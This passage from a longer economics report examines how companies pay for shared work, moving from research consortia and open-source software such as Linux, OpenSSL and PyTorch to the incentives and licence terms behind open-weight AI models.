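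Sturdy argues that the companies were protecting their position against newer biotechnology firms rather than acting out of public spirit. The map was just as useful whatever their motives. By 2005, even the consortium's most confident commercial competitors had decided to release their own SNPs.

The drug company Merck had already paid for a similar project by itself. In 1994, it announced an initial $10 million for university researchers to identify and publish pieces of human genes, partly to prevent others from patenting them. The project had published over 800,000 sequences by 1998. Olson described this situation, in which one member of a group gains enough to pay the whole cost itself.

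### Rivalry, subsidies and clear goals

| | SEMATECH | Japanese consortia | SNP Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between members | Many sold competing chips | Often not direct rivals | Sold competing drugs, but not maps |
| Outside money | About half, from the government until 1996 | Government subsidies of varying size | About a third, from a charity |
| Goal | Finer circuits, then stronger equipment makers | Varied from project to project | A set number of SNPs in two years |
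| Main result | Probably some savings; members kept paying without a subsidy | About 5 per cent more American patents | 1.8 million SNPs, against a target of 300,000 |

Rivals can evidently work together if the joint research is far enough from what they sell. Chipmakers buy manufacturing equipment and drug companies use genetic maps, so members of both American consortia shared the cost of something they needed but didn't sell. The three companies that left SEMATECH complained about its aims, not about helping competitors. The Japanese results fit this pattern. Rivalry did less measurable harm there than the theory suggests, perhaps because the government often avoided putting direct rivals together.

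Outside money seems to matter most at the start. The Wellcome Trust's $14 million helped bring in the drug companies, and SEMATECH continued after its subsidy ended. But all three cases began with outside money, so none shows that companies would have set up a consortium entirely at their own expense.

A clear goal made the SNP Consortium much easier to run. Everyone could see whether a laboratory had found its 16,250 SNPs that quarter, while SEMATECH's members could reasonably disagree about whether grants to equipment makers were helping them. The SNP Consortium could set exact targets because a pilot study had already shown that its method worked, finding about 8,000 likely SNPs. Most research is less predictable, and the Japanese consortia did best with basic research, which is especially hard to plan. In AI, a shared dataset or set of tests would be more like the SNP map than a joint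 model, since partners may want different things from a model and some may hope to sell access to it.

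## How has open-source software paid for shared work?

Open-source software lets companies share work without a consortium's contracts and membership fees. Anyone may use, change and pass on the code, and a company that contributes nothing gets the same code as one that contributes a lot. Thousands of engineers write open-source software as part of their jobs, even though the theory of free-riding suggests that few companies would pay for it. Some widely used programs have still been badly short of money.

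### Why companies write code for Linux

Linus Torvalds started Linux in 1991 as a student in Finland. It now runs most of the world's servers and, as part of Android, most smartphones. Its central part, the kernel, manages the hardware for all other programs. Torvalds released version 7.3 of the kernel on 18 October 2026, with a record 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them new to the project (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*). *Linux Kernel Development* (Corbet, Kroah-Hartman and McPherson, 2012) put the usual number at 8,000 to 12,000 changes per release.

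Companies employ most Linux kernel developers. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, traced changes in the April release to 225 employers. Intel's staff wrote 10.8 per cent of the changes, Google's 7.5, AMD's 6.6, Red Hat's 6.5 and Qualcomm's 5.6. People working without an employer wrote only 4.2 per cent, and Corbet couldn't find out who paid for another 11.7 per cent.

Intel writes code that makes Linux work on its chips. It contributes this code to the shared kernel, instead of giving it to customers privately, mainly because private code is harder to maintain. A new kernel comes out every nine or ten weeks, and its internal parts keep changing. For version 7.0, the developer Kees Cook introduced a new way for kernel code to request memory and updated thousands of places that used the old one. His update did not cover code that companies had kept to themselves.

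Suppose a company keeps a driver (the code that lets Linux use a device) private and spends $50,000 fitting it to each new kernel, or $300,000 a year for six releases. Getting the driver into the shared kernel might cost $400,000, because reviewers ask for changes. After that, anyone who changes the kernel must also fix any drivers the change affects, so the company's upkeep costs fall sharply. If they fell to zero, contributing would pay for itself in 16 months. Rivals gain little from the driver, since it only works with the company's hardware.

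The kernel's licence adds some pressure to share changes, because a company that distributes a changed version must give its customers the source code. But the licence doesn't require anyone to prepare that code for inclusion in the shared kernel. A cloud company that runs its changed version only on its own servers can keep the code secret.

The kernel also relies on maintainers, senior developers who each look after one part, check the changes to it and decide which to accept. Corbet's *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026) counts the work of both writing and checking changes for an earlier release.

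| Employer | Share of changes written | Share of other people's changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| AMD | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |

The people Meta pays handle more of other contributors' work than those at any other company, though they write a relatively small share of the code themselves.

Very little of this money passes through a common fund. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the kernel and many other projects, expected to take in $311.3 million in 2025, including $133.3 million from memberships and donations. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts spending on the kernel at $8.4 million, about 3 per cent of total expenses. If only 1,000 of the kernel's developers worked on it full-time at $150,000 a year each, their employers would be spending $150 million. Companies mostly contribute by lending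 staff, as SEMATECH's members partly did, except that each company decides what its own staff work on.

AI may be changing how the cost of contributing code compares with the cost of maintaining a private version. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that a third to a half of 648 changes merged for the next release looked like low-priority work driven by AI. He described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed", even though they use several leading AI models to help with reviews. AI could also make private versions cheaper to maintain. If the private driver needed only $5,000 of work per release, and getting it accepted still cost $400,000, contributing would take 13 years to pay off. The number of contributors is still rising, so companies don't seem to be withdrawing yet.

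### Careers, complements and modules

Economists became interested in open source around 2000, when they noticed skilled programmers apparently working for free. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) argue that much of this work helps programmers get better jobs later. Anyone can see who wrote a piece of open code and how good it is, so programmers can build a reputation from it. When code is written inside a company, outsiders may never learn who did what.

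Lerner and Tirole also explain why companies contribute. A firm may give away software to sell a complement such as consulting, just as Nvidia gives away models to sell chips. Developers' own motives can work together with the company's, since its decisions depend partly on its staff. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds that individual developers often lead the campaign inside a company to donate its AI software to a foundation.

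A career motive doesn't guarantee that developers keep contributing. Corbet followed 5,424 developers who made their first contribution to the Linux kernel between 2019 and 2022. About 36 per cent contributed to only one release, and just under 20 per cent were still contributing in 2025. Developers also build a reputation more easily by adding a new feature than by spending years checking other people's code.

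Johnson (2002) treats open-source code as a public good in *Open Source Software: Private Provision of a Public Good*. Each programmer decides whether to write an improvement that everyone can then use. A simplified version with identical programmers shows why a larger community may not help. Suppose the improvement is worth v to each programmer and costs c to write. A programmer who writes it gains v − c, while one who waits gains v if somebody else writes it and nothing otherwise. If all of them are equally likely to write it, writing and waiting must be equally good, which happens when the chance that nobody else writes it is c/v.

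If the cost is half the benefit, each of two programmers writes the improvement with a probability of 50 per cent, so it gets written 75 per cent of the time. Programmers are more likely to wait for someone else as the group grows, so the figure falls to 54 per cent with ten programmers and approaches 50 per cent with a very large number.

A large community does help when programmers differ, as real ones do, because it is more likely to include someone who badly needs the improvement or can write it cheaply. If the keenest programmers would spend $5,000 to gain $100,000, the chance that nobody writes the improvement falls towards 5 per cent as the community grows. Linux benefits a great deal from such differences. For example, thousands of users may want a particular network card to work, but its manufacturer wants this far more than any of them.

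How a program is built also affects whether companies share the work of writing it. In *The Architecture of Participation*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) study modules, which are parts that people can write and replace separately. Suppose two companies each need a program that is worth $10 million to them and costs $6 million to write. If the program is a single block, one company writes it and gains $4 million while the other waits and gains $10 million. If it divides into two equal modules, each company can write one for $3 million, use both, and gain $7 million. Neither would then gain by stopping, because it would save $3 million but lose a module worth $5 million.

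Dividing the program into modules doesn't remove the temptation to wait, because each company would still prefer the other to write both. But it allows an outcome in which both companies work and neither regrets it, which was impossible when the program was one block. Modules also make experiments safer, because a developer can try a new version of one module and keep it only if it is better, without touching the rest. Johnson adds that a modular design increases development only if there are enough developers.

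### What would software cost without open source?

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that firms would need to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist (abstract, quoted in Willison, 2024). This is the best-known estimate of what companies save.

Hoffmann and colleagues began with records of which open-source packages companies use in their products and on their websites. They counted the lines of code in each package, used a standard formula to convert lines into months of work, and multiplied by programmers' wages. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, or between $1.2 billion and $6.2 billion depending on whose wages they used.

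The researchers then multiplied the cost of writing each package by the number of companies that use it, which gave $8.8 trillion. This is what companies would pay if they had to buy or develop the software themselves, according to the Open Logistics Foundation's *Experts' blog*. It is about 2,100 times the cost of writing everything once. Companies already spend around $3.4 trillion a year on software. Adding $8.8 trillion would bring the total to $12.2 trillion, about 3.6 times current spending, so "3.5 times as much" would be more accurate than "3.5 times more".

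It is very unlikely that 2,100 companies would each write the same program. Suppose a package costs $1 million to write and 2,000 companies use it. The method values it at $2 billion, as if each company had written its own copy. Without open source, a software firm could write the package once and sell it to all of them for $5,000 each, or $10 million in total. A company that gained only $3,000 from the package would do without it.

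Replacement cost is therefore closer to a ceiling on what companies would lose. A program may be worth far more to a company than it cost to write, but if the free version disappeared, the company would lose no more than the price of the cheapest substitute. Delays and years of upkeep would add to the loss, however, and the estimate leaves out products that nobody would have started without free software.

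Chad Whitacre, who then worked for the software company Sentry, called the paper "fundamentally flawed" in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (2024) and noted that the Linux Foundation had sponsored it. The Open Source Initiative still used the paper's estimate in *Openness Made All of This Possible*, its July 2026 argument against possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. It said companies would have to spend nearly $9 trillion to rebuild what open source gives them. That is the total for thousands of separate rebuilds, while a single shared one would cost about $4 billion.

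Five per cent of open-source developers created 96 per cent of the $8.8 trillion in value. For anyone planning to pool work, this may be more useful to know than the total, because a project with thousands of contributors can still depend on a few dozen of them.

### Heartbleed and the cost of upkeep

OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic for a large share of websites, had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations when security researchers revealed a serious flaw in it in April 2014. They named the flaw Heartbleed. An attacker could ask a server to repeat a short message while greatly overstating its length. The server would then send back the message and up to 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The faulty code had been public for two years.

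Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, shows that people may not be looking for bugs in open code, despite Linus's law, quoted by Lambert, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A company whose network card doesn't work under Linux knows it has a problem and what the repair would be worth, but OpenSSL seemed to work well, so its users had no fixes of their own to contribute.

A thorough security check is closer to a pure public good than a device driver is, because it helps every user a little but doesn't help any single company enough to justify paying for it alone. Most of OpenSSL's income came from consulting, and consulting customers generally pay for work they need themselves.

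Within weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure in April 2014, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, among other things. The sums were trivial for companies of this size, as the SNP Consortium's $3 million fee was for drug companies, so few had much to gain by refusing to pay. This was also true before Heartbleed, but the companies paid only after the damage had made the danger obvious.

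### Disputes over hosted software

In other cases, the company that wrote the software had plenty of staff but struggled to earn enough to pay them. Elastic developed the search program Elasticsearch, and the company now called Redis maintained a popular database of the same name. Both made money partly by running the software for customers, but cloud companies such as Amazon could legally use the free code to offer the same service.

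Suppose hosting costs either company $70 a month per customer, and the developer needs another $30 to pay its programmers. The cloud company can charge $80 and make a profit, while the developer loses money at any price below $100. The cloud company also has an advantage with customers who already rent its servers.

Elastic tightened the licence for Elasticsearch in January 2021. Under one of the new options, anyone selling the software as a service had to publish the code of the whole service, which no large cloud company wanted to do. Amazon took the last version under the old licence and developed it separately as OpenSearch, which programmers call a fork. Redis made a similar change in March 2024, and just over a week later the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Elastic and Redis have both since brought back an open-source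 licence as an option.

Amazon and Google compete in cloud hosting, yet both were willing to pay for the same database. They paid more once the free version depended on them, so they had been free-riding at least to some degree. However, an Amazon engineer was already on the small team in charge of Redis.

Forks limit what the owner of a shared project can do, but they also bring back duplicated work, since two teams now fix similar faults in similar programs. Companies can reduce the risk of a fork by giving a project to a neutral foundation. Amazon moved OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in 2024, and the foundation's board chair, Nithya Ruff, contrasts OpenSearch with projects that a single organisation dominates. Companies that only use software can fork it as well. The Linux Foundation reports that large financial institutions did so for the first time in 2025 with Fluxnova, a program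 for managing business processes.

### PyTorch leaves Meta

PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, gives a better test of whether neutral control brings in more contributors, because it stayed free and only its control changed. Meta released it in 2016 and ran the project until September 2022, when it handed PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) lists AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia alongside Meta on the governing board.

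*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compares PyTorch before the move with Google's TensorFlow and with Transformers, a library that the start-up Hugging Face maintains for downloading and adapting models. In all three, the host company wrote about 80 per cent of the changes. Ten interviews with developers showed that some outside companies contributed to make the software run well on their chips, some to fix faults that affected them, and some because they were under contract. But the host had the final say and could even change the licence.

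Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, studied 4,138 people who contributed to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023. After Meta transferred PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, participation by staff of other large companies rose by about 25 per cent compared with other contributors, and stayed higher. All of the increase came from chip makers. Cloud providers and companies that build applications with PyTorch took part about as much as before.

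Yue and Nagle's explanation is that chip makers had feared a "hold-up". Suppose a chip maker spends $20 million making PyTorch run well on its chips. The work is useless for anything else, so whoever controls PyTorch could later exploit the chip maker's dependence, for instance by favouring a rival's chips. A chip maker that expects this will spend less on PyTorch. Application developers have less to fear because they contribute mostly to make PyTorch easier to use, and they get that benefit immediately.

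Demand for AI chips also rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave chip makers another reason to work on PyTorch. Yue and Nagle account for this by comparing PyTorch with TensorFlow, which Google still controlled, and get the same result. Chip makers may still have favoured PyTorch because more researchers were adopting it, regardless of who controlled it.

The gain was also small compared with Meta's own work. Meta's staff made over 70 per cent of the changes in the period studied, while the 72 outside companies that Yue and Nagle followed made about 7 per cent. A one-quarter rise in those companies' changes would add about 1.8 per cent to the total, and a fall of less than 3 per cent in Meta's work would cancel that out. Meta's participation did fall after a brief rise, and the number of contributors overall grew only slightly. Osborne and colleagues cite similar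 findings from other foundations. In OpenStack, a free system for running cloud computing, 10 per cent of the companies made 80 per cent of the changes.

A foundation can organise work that no company would do for itself. Every change to PyTorch has to pass automatic tests on many kinds of hardware, and the PyTorch Foundation reports that Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia supply machines and engineers for these tests. But a foundation can't make companies return their improvements. OpenInfra's *Stewardship, Not Ownership* says that companies using OpenStack wrote useful extensions that never made it back into the shared code, so their versions slowly drifted apart. Open quarrels seldom caused the splits. Lambert describes AI companies doing much the same with their training tools.

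### Can companies share a model the way they share code?

Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, admits in its annual report that there is still no "Linux" of AI models to compete with the big proprietary ones. But the software around open models, such as llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers, attracts contributions in much the same way as the Linux kernel.

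*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) analysed 7,681 sets of changes to llama.cpp. The share written by independent developers fell from about 65 per cent in the project's first months in 2023 to about 30 per cent by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. The program now supports 17 kinds of hardware, including chips from Intel, Huawei and Qualcomm. Lee and colleagues worry that such companies are gaining control of software that people adopted to escape the cloud. They also cite earlier research which found that model files mostly stay unchanged after release, while users move on to newer models.

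A programmer can usually find the few lines of code behind a fault and change them. A neural network has no such lines, because each ability depends on a great many weights and most weights affect several abilities. Suppose one contributor improves a model's French by raising one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, while another improves its programming by lowering the same weight to 0.48. Averaging the two gives 0.505, which undoes most of the first change and all of the second. The same conflict may occur across billions of weights. When two programmers change the same line of code, their tools flag the conflict, but conflicts between weights can be found only by testing the merged model.

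Changes to a model are also harder to review. A Linux kernel maintainer can read a change before accepting it, but nobody can read a change to a billion weights. A model's maintainer would have to run broad tests instead, which take computing power and could miss a hidden fault. Work on a model also may not last. A driver written for Linux ten years ago may still be useful, but when a lab trains a new model from scratch, people who adapted the old one have to start again.

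Researchers have made some progress with merging separately trained models. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman and colleagues showed that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies of one model can produce a better model that costs no more to run. The copies must usually start from the same weights to stay similar enough to combine. Companies now merge large models too. For *Command A* (2025), a model with 111 billion parameters, the Canadian company Cohere had separate teams train versions for areas such as code and mathematics, then merged them. But Cohere chose the starting point, the goals and the tests, so it didn't have to reconcile the plans of different owners.

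*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, comes closer to independent modules. Every contributor gets the same public model and trains an additional "expert" on its own data, without having to share that data. The institute then combines the experts into one mixture-of-experts model without training them together. On 31 tests, the combined model did 41 per cent better on average than the public model alone. A contributor can also withdraw its expert later, as a programmer can remove a module.

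In FlexOlmo, each contributor trains separate weights, which removes much of the conflict between them. But every added expert makes the model larger. The biggest version had 37 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion in Kimi K2, so the results don't show that outsiders could build a leading model this way. An expert also works only with the public model it was trained with, so somebody has to pay for that model in full before anyone can contribute. The Allen Institute paid for FlexOlmo's.

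## When does it pay a company to fund an open model?

A company will usually fund an open model only if the model brings in money indirectly, for example by helping it sell more chips, attract developers or take business from a rival. These returns can shrink within a year or two. Meta, which became known in AI for its free models, now keeps its best model closed.

### Selling chips and cloud services

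Nvidia hopes that its free Nemotron models will increase its sales of software as well as chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Only sales that Nvidia would not have made without the models help recover their cost. If Nvidia kept 70 cents of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit, it would need about $37 billion of extra sales to cover the reported $26 billion cost of its open-model effort.

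In July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other organisations signed an open letter against early restrictions on open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights create competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, applications and services. Many of the signatories sell something that goes with a model, such as servers (Dell) or cloud computing (Microsoft).

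Nvidia would have less reason to fund open models if customers ran them mostly on other companies' chips, and this is getting easier. Meta's latest large open model runs on chips from AMD, Apple and Intel as well as Nvidia's, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Alibaba's complement to its open models is cloud hosting. It releases Qwen models for anyone to download and charges businesses to run them on Alibaba Cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement. But other cloud companies can host the same weights, so Alibaba profits only from customers who prefer its service. If competitors took most of the hosting business, Alibaba would be paying to develop models that mainly earned money for them.

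### Winning developers, staff and outside help

A little-known company can use an open release to get noticed. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and did so badly that the company opened the later ones, according to the technology newsletter Interconnected. Almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found those models cheap and effective. In July 2026, Kimi K3 made the front page of the New York Times. But once a company is famous, it has less need to attract attention with free models.

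Larger companies hope to set a standard. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Meta opened its Llama models mainly to gain market share and build an ecosystem around the company, as Jamison and Yu (2026) note in *Competing for the Future of AI*. When many developers build on one family of models, they write tools and guides that make those models more attractive to other developers. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen. But a standard is worth little to its owner if developers can easily move to another model.

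The effect on recruitment is harder to value. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that openness helped Meta hire, because researchers like to work on systems that many people will use. A year later Meta was recruiting from closed rivals, including OpenAI, with some offers reportedly worth over $100 million. The team it assembled made its first release a closed model. Evidently, a company as rich as Meta can attract researchers with high pay instead of openness.

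Outsiders may also improve the model or the software around it. Meta says open releases help safety research advance across the field. Muse Spark Open runs on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, which many companies helped to write. In the Fortune commentary *Has the AI race shifted*, Shao and Graylin (2026) argue that Chinese labs released their weights partly to draw on researchers around the world.

Meta also has a way to get feedback from a closed model. It offers Muse Spark 1.2 at a much lower price to customers who let Meta train on their inputs and the model's answers, according to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*. This may give Meta more feedback than an open release would, since a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't have to send anything back. If enough customers accept such offers, a developer has less reason to open a model to get feedback.

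### Lowering a rival's prices

A company that doesn't depend on selling models can gain by making them cheap. Meta, for example, earns most of its money from advertising. In July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", as Jamison and Yu report. If free Llama models forced OpenAI to charge less, Meta would lose little, and OpenAI would have less to spend on competing with it.

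Suppose a closed company sells 10 trillion tokens a month at $5 per million, of which $2 is profit, so it makes $20 million a month. If a free model of similar quality forces the price down to $3.50 and sales don't change, the company's profit falls to $5 million. The maker of the free model loses money from the price cut only if it also sells tokens.

In July 2026, Meta began charging businesses for access to a model for the first time. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, was closed, and Quartz (2026) reports that Meta charged $1.25 for every million tokens a customer sent to it and $4.25 for every million it produced. Zuckerberg said this was roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models and, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, complained of other labs' "very high margins". Meta could therefore undercut its rivals without releasing a free model, and free models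 now threaten its own sales as well.

Open weights make a price cut harder to reverse. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla calls the first increase by an open developer. But other companies could keep hosting the same weights for less.

Nobody knows how much of the fall in prices is due to open models. Shao and Graylin report that OpenAI cut one model's price by 80 per cent, and that a new DeepSeek model of similar quality still cost 60 per cent less per task. But OpenAI may have cut its price because its costs had fallen or closed rivals had become cheaper.

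### Does the return come now or later?

Jamison and Yu tried to measure how far the immediate benefits of openness cover its cost. They used monthly data from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. The data came from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. To measure adoption, they counted the developers who built on each model each month. The median was eight and the maximum 534.

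They also gave every model an openness score between 0 and 1, which is the average of six marks for its weights, licence, training data, design, freedom to fine-tune and freedom to run.

Their economic model has two stages. Owners choose how open to make their models, and application developers then choose which to build on. An owner keeps adding openness until

cost of a little more openness = extra return now + extra return later.

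The cost of funding an open model includes the help openness gives rivals. The return now comes from developers who adopt the model straight away and may buy other services from its owner. Jamison and Yu estimate that this return covers less than half the cost.

Funding an open model also helps a company improve its next one. Developers who build on the open model find faults and produce examples and methods that the company can use in training. The improved model then attracts more developers. Jamison and Yu find that 100 more developers are associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the next generation's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the best model in the data scores 0.575. That is a large gain, but the average model in this part of the data had only 24 developers, which would correspond to a gain of about 0.012.

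Jamison and Yu estimate that openness attracts the most extra developers to weak models. The effect shrinks as quality rises, and above a quality score of about 0.43 openness attracts no extra developers. They suggest that the best models are too large for most developers to run themselves, so being able to download them matters less.

Of the four owners compared separately, only Alibaba, which owns Qwen, had a clear short-term return. For DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a return of zero. This fits Alibaba's position as a large cloud company that can sell hosting to Qwen's users.

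The long-term return depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Jamison and Yu had no accounts showing what openness cost each company, so they inferred the cost from how open the companies had chosen to be. For this they used a simplified version of the decision in which each adopter was worth 2.5 units. In the next step, they estimated an adopter's value at only 0.03 units. They considered repeating the two steps until the figures agreed, but the calculation was unstable.

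They also assumed that the benefit of a slightly better model grows in proportion to its quality, because the industry's history is too short to estimate the relationship properly. The link between adoption and later quality comes from only 62 pairs of models. A company with popular models may also find it easier to raise money, and could use that money to build a better successor without learning anything from its users.

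The equation has no separate terms for recruitment or weakening a rival, so some of the apparent long-term return may come from these motives. Because all 95 models had downloadable weights, the results compare more open releases with less open ones and can't show whether a company would have earned more by keeping its weights private.

### Harvest, defend or dominate

Xu and colleagues study a different risk, that openness makes it easier for customers to leave. In their economic model, an established AI company (the incumbent) sells access to its AI model to a business that adapts it for an application. In the next period, a second AI company (the entrant) arrives with its own model. The incumbent's published code, settings and documentation make its model cheaper to adapt, but the business can reuse much of this material with the entrant's model, so openness also lowers the cost of switching.

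The incumbent's openness, η, divides the cost of adapting the entrant's model by 1 + η, so a business saves 60 per cent of that cost when η is 1.5. A business that has used the incumbent's model a lot knows its faults and how to get good results from it. This experience divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where Q is how much the business used the model and k is how much it learns from each unit of use. When both companies charge the same in the second period, the business stays if kQ is at least η.

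The incumbent then has three sensible strategies:

- **Harvest:** be fully open and charge a high fee, then let the customer go.
- **Defend:** charge a high fee but limit openness enough to keep the customer.
- **Dominate:** charge a low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily, which allows more openness without losing the customer.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a business that earns 5 for each unit of use. The incumbent can charge 2.5 or 0.5 per unit in the first period and choose any openness up to 1.5. In the second period, competition holds the fee at 0.5. First-period use is (1 + η)(5 − fee)/2.

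Under Harvest, use is 2.5 × 2.5/2 = 3.125, so the incumbent earns about 7.8 in the first period and nothing in the second. Suppose k is 0.22. Under Defend, the incumbent must limit openness to about 0.38 to keep the customer at the high fee. Use falls to 1.72, which brings in 4.3, but the customer stays and pays another 3.9 in the second period. The total is 8.2, so Defend earns more than Harvest. The table gives the incumbent's total earnings for three values of k.

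| Learning k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.22 | 7.8 | **8.2** | 7.8 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | **9.0** |

With these numbers, Harvest is best up to a k of about 0.19, and Defend is best from there to about 0.24. Openness therefore falls sharply when learning becomes important enough to make keeping the customer worthwhile, then rises again. At k = 0.25, the incumbent chooses openness of about 1.29, close to the maximum.

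Many companies use tools that work with any model. Their experience carries over when they switch, so k is low for them and the incumbent is unlikely to keep them. The example also assumes that the two models are about equally good. A business will often switch to a much better model even if it has learned a lot about the old one.

The fee is the more serious difficulty for open weights. Xu and colleagues assume that the incumbent sets the price of using its model. But if anyone may host the weights, another company can offer the same model for less, so a strategy of full openness with a high fee no longer works.

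### Hosts that don't pay the maker

Until July 2026, cloud companies could download a Kimi model, run it on their own machines and sell access without a deal with its developer, Moonshot. The hosts kept the revenue from their customers, although Moonshot had paid for the research. Interconnected points out that Chinese open labs earned money only by selling access to their models directly, and few customers abroad used those services.

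Moonshot changed its license terms with Kimi K3. A company that sells access to models and has total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months must now reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The limit covers all revenue, including affiliates', so it applies to almost every cloud company that resells models. Businesses can still run K3 for their own staff for free. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

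Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage in August. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT mentions one existing agreement, with the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International.

A 30 per cent share of a host's revenue can be far more than 30 per cent of its profit. If a host sells $100 million of access to K3 and spends $60 million serving it, paying the share cuts its profit from $40 million to $10 million. If serving costs $75 million, the host loses $5 million and will either raise its price or drop the model.

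Not all of the hosts that paid nothing were free-riding. A large cloud company that signs an agreement for K3 after hosting earlier Kimi models for free was probably free-riding, since it turned out to be willing to pay. But Moonshot would gain nothing by charging a small host that would switch to another free model if charged, so that host wasn't free-riding.

Hosts also help Moonshot. It had so few chips when K3 appeared that it paused new sign-ups, and some customers won't send data to a Chinese company. Shao and Graylin see outside hosting as an advantage of open weights for Chinese labs, since foreign cloud companies pay for the computing.

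Charging hosts brings a legal risk. American courts might treat a downloaded model as information, which the government has limited power to block. But a contract to pay Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, so the government could stop it more easily, for example by placing Moonshot on a sanctions list.

### What the licences demand

Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 let almost anyone use the model for free, but companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. That affected only a few very large rivals. Later licences followed this pattern with much lower limits, and some specifically charge companies that host the model.

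| Model | Date | Credit | Permission or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | "Built with" label | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need a licence |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue must show the name | None |
| Devstral 2 (Mistral) | December 2025 | Licence notice only | Companies with over $20 million monthly revenue get no rights |
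| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Same limits as K2 | Hosts with over $20 million yearly revenue need an agreement |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | "Built with Muse" label | Companies above a $20 million revenue limit need a licence |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI), Muse Glimmer | August 2025, August 2026 | Licence notice only | None |

The models in the last row use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets companies of any size use, change and sell the models. In July 2025, Alibaba used the same licence for its Qwen releases, and Z.ai used the equally permissive MIT licence. A company that wants its model to become a standard has good reason to choose permissive terms. By April 2025, Willison thought Llama's licence was becoming a liability because developers could choose from several good models with fewer conditions.

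Developers tend to release small models under more permissive licences. Mistral released the 24-billion-parameter version of Devstral 2 under Apache 2.0 on the same day that it restricted the 123-billion-parameter version. Meta also chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a PC with one consumer graphics chip, as Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model*. Many users can run such models themselves, so the developer gives up little hosting income. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and needs two top-end Mac Studio computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, so most customers will pay someone to host it.

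In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Lambert says that almost nobody complied with the requirements to credit Llama and Kimi. He expects many companies to ignore Meta's new licence too, and Meta to pursue only the worst cases. A limit on hosts is easier to enforce because hosts advertise the models they sell.

Some terms also affect other labs' research. The Muse licence applies to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether other labs can safely train on them. Databricks, which sells access to Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the outputs to build anything that competes with those models. Neither restriction covers the methods in published technical reports.

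### Where Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI stand

Meta has changed course twice in 2026. In April it broke with its approach to Llama by launching Muse Spark without releasing the weights, so few people could use the model outside Meta's own products (Fortune, 2026). It opened the small Muse Glimmer in August, but in September it wouldn't say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It released Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

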